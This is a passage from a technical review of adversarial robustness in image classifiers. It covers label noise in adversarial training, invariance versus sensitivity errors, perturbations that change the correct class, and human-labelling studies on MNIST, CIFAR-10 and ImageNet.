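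*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the assumption of clusters. It shows that robust error is at least 1/4 once the number of training examples, m, satisfies m ≥ (8N/ρ) · ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover all possible inputs. For all possible 28 × 28 images and ε = 0.2, the required number of examples has more than 500 digits, but networks trained on MNIST show the vulnerability with 50,000.

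No general theorem can close this gap, because Paleka and Sanyal construct a distribution on which some classifier fits a number of noisy examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, yet remains robust almost everywhere. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on the structure of the data or on how networks behave around the isolated points they fit.

Robustness also depends on which images are mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in a version of CIFAR-10 with about 9% human labelling mistakes. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels, while random mistakes at the same rate reduced robustness more. People mislabelled unusual images more often, and these have fewer neighbours for an attacker to exploit.

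### When altered images keep their old labels

Adversarial training can also create label noise. It alters an image to make the recorded label seem less likely to the classifier, then trains on the altered image with that same label. If the alteration has changed the label distribution, the old label no longer matches it. Suppose an image certainly shows a cat, but its altered version has only a 0.9 probability of being a cat. Under the definition in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), labelling every such altered image "cat" amounts to 10% label noise.

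This noise need not change the most likely label. The altered image is still most likely a cat, so a learner with unlimited data would classify it correctly. The harm comes from training a network on limited data to be certain about ambiguous inputs. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the mismatch that, for small perturbations, grows with ε and with the uncertainty of the original labels. If the original labels are certain, the bound does not guarantee any mismatch.

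They use the idea to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during adversarial training and then declines. In one experiment, they altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using attacks on an adversarially trained network, and then used standard training to fit a new network to them. With perturbations of 16/255, the new network's test error fell and later rose again. This did not happen with unaltered images, or with random noise as large as 80/255.

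In adversarial training, overfitting depended on the perturbation size and on how confidently a group of networks classified the training images, as the theory predicts. When training continued beyond 1,000 passes through the data, the robust error of a large network fell a second time. Ordinary training shows the same pattern when many labels are wrong. These experiments show that altering the inputs does not by itself cause overfitting, but they do not establish that people would label the altered images differently.

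The remedy is to replace the old label with

λ · (prediction of an earlier adversarially trained network) + (1 − λ) · (old label).

A "temperature" setting controls how confident the prediction is. Dong and colleagues choose the temperature and λ automatically, by finding the values that give the best predictions of the labels of attacked validation images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent when robust accuracy peaked and at the end of training.

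| Labels for altered images | Robust, peak | Robust, end | Natural, peak | Natural, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 47.35 | 41.42 | 82.67 | 84.91 |
| Mixed, fixed settings | 48.76 | 46.33 | 82.89 | 85.49 |
| Mixed, automatic settings | 49.05 | 48.80 | 84.26 | 84.47 |

With the automatic settings, the late decline in robust accuracy shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25. Engineers usually deal with robust overfitting by stopping training when robust accuracy peaks, which lowered natural accuracy by 2.2 points with the old labels but only 0.2 points with the automatic settings. But natural accuracy stayed near 84%, while ordinary training reached 92% to 95% in the other CIFAR-10 experiments, so the mismatch in labels probably accounts for a small part of the gap in natural accuracy.

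### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Later methods have surpassed the early scores. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* gave a natural accuracy of 79.6% and a robust accuracy of 41.9%. Two years later, robust self-training reached 89.7% and 63.1%. The 2026 comparisons described earlier include a network with a robust accuracy of 70.7%, and robust networks with natural accuracies of up to 94%.

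Natural and robust accuracy have therefore risen together, on the same test photographs and at the same perturbation size, so the early networks were not yet at a limit set by the data. Differences in the attacks are unlikely to explain the rise, since the 2026 standard tests are harder to pass than the early ones.

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues tested only the restricted version, with a much weaker attack of about 1.3/255. Ordinary training reached 93.5% natural accuracy, while one setting of TRADES reached 90.8% natural accuracy and 82.3% robust accuracy.

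On CIFAR-10, robust networks still trail the best ordinary network mentioned above, which has 99.5% natural accuracy, by at least five points. Larger networks, more images and better labels have each reduced the loss of accuracy in some experiments, but these results don't establish how much of the remaining gap a better training method could close.

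## Perturbations that change the correct answer

An attacker who makes large enough changes to an image can change its correct label, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. A classifier that still answers "3" is then wrong, but its answer counts as correct in robust accuracy, which is measured against the original image's label. Rotations and program rewrites also sometimes change the correct label.

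### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define these failures with an oracle O, which gives the correct label of any input, or no label if the input shows nothing recognisable. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people. Suppose that a classifier f labels an input x correctly and that another input z lies within ε of x.

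- f makes a sensitivity error if f(z) ≠ f(x) although O(z) = O(x).
- f makes an invariance error if f(z) = f(x) although z has a clear label and O(z) ≠ O(x).

Their formal definition of a sensitivity error leaves out the condition on O(z). Like most work on robustness, it assumes that no change within ε alters the correct label.

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different correct label. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that is robust within ε of x makes an invariance error. If ε is smaller, robustness within ε does not protect against larger changes that preserve the correct label. In one example, a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is hard to see. No single ε can make a classifier robust to that noise and still require it to change its label for the pineapple.

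This limit applies to training with a fixed ε, not to classifiers in general, because a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would make neither kind of error.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a distance, we could store one example of each class, and the nearest stored example would always have the right label. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others. Alignment is a very demanding standard, however. A distance under which labels change at roughly the same radius around every input would already be useful, and the theorem does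 not show how hard one is to find.

### A task with an overly robust feature

Tramèr and colleagues also construct a task in which training against large perturbations rewards the wrong feature. The true class t is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ always equals t/2, and the oracle reads its sign. A second feature, x₂, equals t or −t. In the world at large it is almost unrelated to the class, but the people who collect the data remove unusual inputs, and in what remains x₂ equals t with probability

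(1 + 1/(1 + α)) / 2

for a small α. The other d features each carry a little information about t. A share δ of the recorded labels is wrong.

Let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.99. This is enough to reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the correct label, but not the sign of x₂. For α = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the definitions give these percentages:

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with the oracle after the worst change |
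|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Sign of x₂ | 98 | 98 | 0 |

By robust accuracy, the classifier that uses the irrelevant feature looks far better. (The paper puts its robust accuracy above 1 − α/2, or 99% here, but that formula leaves out the label noise.)

The paper also states that the most accurate classifier on the collected data is vulnerable to tiny perturbations because it gives weight to the d weak features. This does not follow, because the recorded label depends on the input only through x₁. The sign of x₁ is therefore the best prediction, and no perturbation smaller than 1/2 changes it. A learner with limited data might still use the weak features and make sensitivity errors. Training it against perturbations of 0.99 would replace those errors with invariance errors, while training against perturbations just below 1/2 need not cause either kind of error.

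MNIST has a similar feature. The number of bright pixels is probably a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but Tramèr and colleagues report that it is a fairly good one in MNIST, even after every pixel has changed by up to 0.4.

### Altered digits and human labels

The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. To alter a test digit, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits until one closely matched it, then moved the test digit towards that match. One version changed a few pixels, about 26 on average in successful cases. The other changed every pixel by up to ε, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

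Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels for a digit were the same new class. The version that changed few pixels succeeded on 55% of digits. With ε = 0.3, the program's alterations succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher's on 26%. With ε = 0.4, the program's succeeded on 37% and the researcher's on 88%, so a better program would probably find many more alterations that change the class.

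The next table compares three models. Binary-ABS is a defence that first reduces each image to black and white. Robust accuracy is measured against the original labels. Agreement is measured only on automatically altered digits to which people gave a new label. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
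|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 33 | 0 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 7 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 60 | 8 |

The agreement figures are based on only about 20 digits at ε = 0.3 and 40 at ε = 0.4. Low agreement is also partly unavoidable, because a classifier that keeps its answer throughout the neighbourhood must be wrong about every digit in these columns. The adversarially trained network's result at ε = 0.4 is more surprising, because the network had almost no robustness at that size, yet its answers usually did not match the new class.

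Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks adversarially with values of ε up to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the training ε rose, and even those trained with ε below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network. Choosing a smaller ε therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### What the score then measures

The clearest case is a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that always repeated the original label would do about as well, since people's labels differed from the original on 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-altered ones. The certificate is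 mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the alteration has made that label wrong.

How far the two standards conflict follows from their definitions, by an argument that is not in the paper. Suppose that for a share c of inputs, some allowed change produces a different clear label. On these inputs, no classifier can both keep its answer throughout the neighbourhood and agree with the oracle throughout it. Therefore

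robust accuracy + share of inputs with oracle agreement throughout T(x) ≤ 2 − c.

If c is 0.88, as the hand-altered digits suggest, a network with 87% robust accuracy can agree with the oracle throughout the neighbourhood for at most 25% of digits. Liu uses the term "error-region" robustness accuracy for accuracy measured against the oracle, to distinguish it from the usual robust accuracy.

The limits from overlapping neighbourhoods do not reflect this conflict because they depend only on the images in the collection, which does not include the altered digits.

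### Checking perturbed photographs

On CIFAR-10, scoring against the original labels can also understate robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

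By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class, so the benchmark counted the network's agreement with people as an error. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.49%. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%.

The panel was small and knew the project, and the images are hard to recognise even without an attack. The 90% does not measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network. Nobody checked whether other changes within 8/255 could alter the class of the remaining 7,371 images. Still, the result makes 100% an implausible target for this benchmark.

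*DecisionRobust* (2026) scores models that answer questions about images, and counts an attack only if the altered image passes a test that the label still holds. For common image perturbations, this check lowered the measured success of attacks on every dataset and model. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead surveyed 330 people on whether they noticed perturbations in photographs of birds. People can notice a perturbation and still identify the species easily, so asking whether they notice it is a poor substitute for asking them for the label.

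### Excessive invariance without robust training

A network's prediction can stay the same when a change to the image alters its correct class, even without robustness training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) allowed image changes of any size. They built an invertible network, so its complete output determines the image. The classifier uses only the part of that output that holds the class scores.

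Jacobsen et al. (2019) took a reversible network's class scores for one image, combined them with the part of its output for another image that the classifier ignores, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of some standard networks. They also used a search to produce nearly the same effect in an ordinary network, so the reversible design was not the cause.

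Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label but not for using all of them. They instead train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored part of the output, and train the network to make that impossible. They prove that the class scores then keep all the information about the label, under certain assumptions about how the altered inputs differ from the training data.

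Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change because they study which class the network predicts. Without a limit, any 8 that a network mistakes for a 3 would count as an invariance error for every correctly classified 3. They also cite evidence that adversarially trained networks are less likely to give different images nearly identical class scores. Robust training may therefore reduce the failure that Jacobsen and colleagues found while increasing invariance errors within ε. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already linked that increase to robust training.

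### Perturbation sizes that depend on the input

One response is to give each input its own neighbourhood. For an input x, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, use the set of points closer to x than to any input from the data distribution whose most likely label is different. A classifier that gives every point the most likely label of the nearest input from that distribution is constant on each neighbourhood. Its robust accuracy over these neighbourhoods therefore equals 1 minus the Bayes error, and no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger neighbourhoods everywhere.

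The earlier example had four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with alternating labels, and the best robust accuracy at ε = 0.6 was 0.8. With the new regions, the boundaries lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and robust accuracy is 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers approach this ideal if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size, but slowly enough to keep the neighbours close. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) also proposes a radius that adapts to the data.

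These regions prevent conflicts between inputs in the data, but they may not match human judgement. Different digits in MNIST are so far apart that a test image altered by at most 0.4 per pixel is still closer to its original than to any training image of another digit. If we estimate the regions from the training images, they contain all the hand-altered digits, and the ideal classifier gives each its original label.

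Several training methods also vary ε between examples because, as *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) explains, some examples lie closer to other classes. *MMA Training* (2018) uses each example's distance from the network's current decision boundary. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses the largest ε that a verifier can certify, up to a fixed perceptual limit, and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks examples by the network's confidence. *CAT* (2020) adapts the training label as well as ε, which could reduce the label noise that Dong and colleagues describe. But boundaries, certificates and confidence all come from the network itself, so they cannot be used to detect a change of class that the network wrongly ignores.

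Graphs allow a more direct test, because researchers can generate them from a known distribution and calculate the most likely class after every change. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) classified nodes by their features and links while an attacker added links to nodes of the other class. In one setting, adding a single link changed the most likely class of 9.1% of nodes. Adding two more links than the node already had changed it for 99.4%.

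Gosch and colleagues call robustness beyond the point where the correct answer changes "over-robustness". In one setting, it made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a standard graph network. Spreading the known labels along the links before classifying lowered this to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy. They also prove that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears if a classifier must change its answer exactly when the most likely class changes. The most accurate classifier meets this standard by definition, so the theorem mainly shows how much the trade-off depends on the definition of robustness.

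### Training on changes of class

Data augmentation can teach a network which features to ignore. In the constructed task, randomising every feature except x₁ would leave a learner only x₁ to rely on. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted, then perturbed. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations and shifts, but at large ε they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

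Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained directly on 500 digits altered by the same kind of program. They tested agreement on 100 digits altered by hand. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
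| Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial and altered digits together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds of example recovered 13 points of agreement but lowered robust accuracy by 10 points. Ten people labeled the altered digits. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the ordinary network on altered digits that kept the labels of their starting images, natural accuracy fell to 7.9%. Those labels are wrong whenever the program succeeds in changing a digit's class.

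### Robust networks and human judgement in 2026

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 42% to 62% at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers confidently assigned different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier's choices matched theirs between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

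The average had to be near 50% because every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers. It is more informative that none of the four classifiers matched people's choices notably more often than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a classifier's agreement with participants and its robust accuracy. However, their pictures were not small perturbations of photographs, and they tested no undefended networks, so the study does not show that robust training causes the disagreement.

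Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a more favourable trend on CIFAR-10. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions these images varied. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the generated images looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

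Networks that were more robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 thus accepted a narrower range of images, while those trained for robustness at 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST ignored real changes of class. The CIFAR-10 perturbations are about ten times smaller and change the class much less often. The confidence threshold may also account for part of the CIFAR-10 trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so requiring 90% confidence excludes more images for them than for an undefended network.
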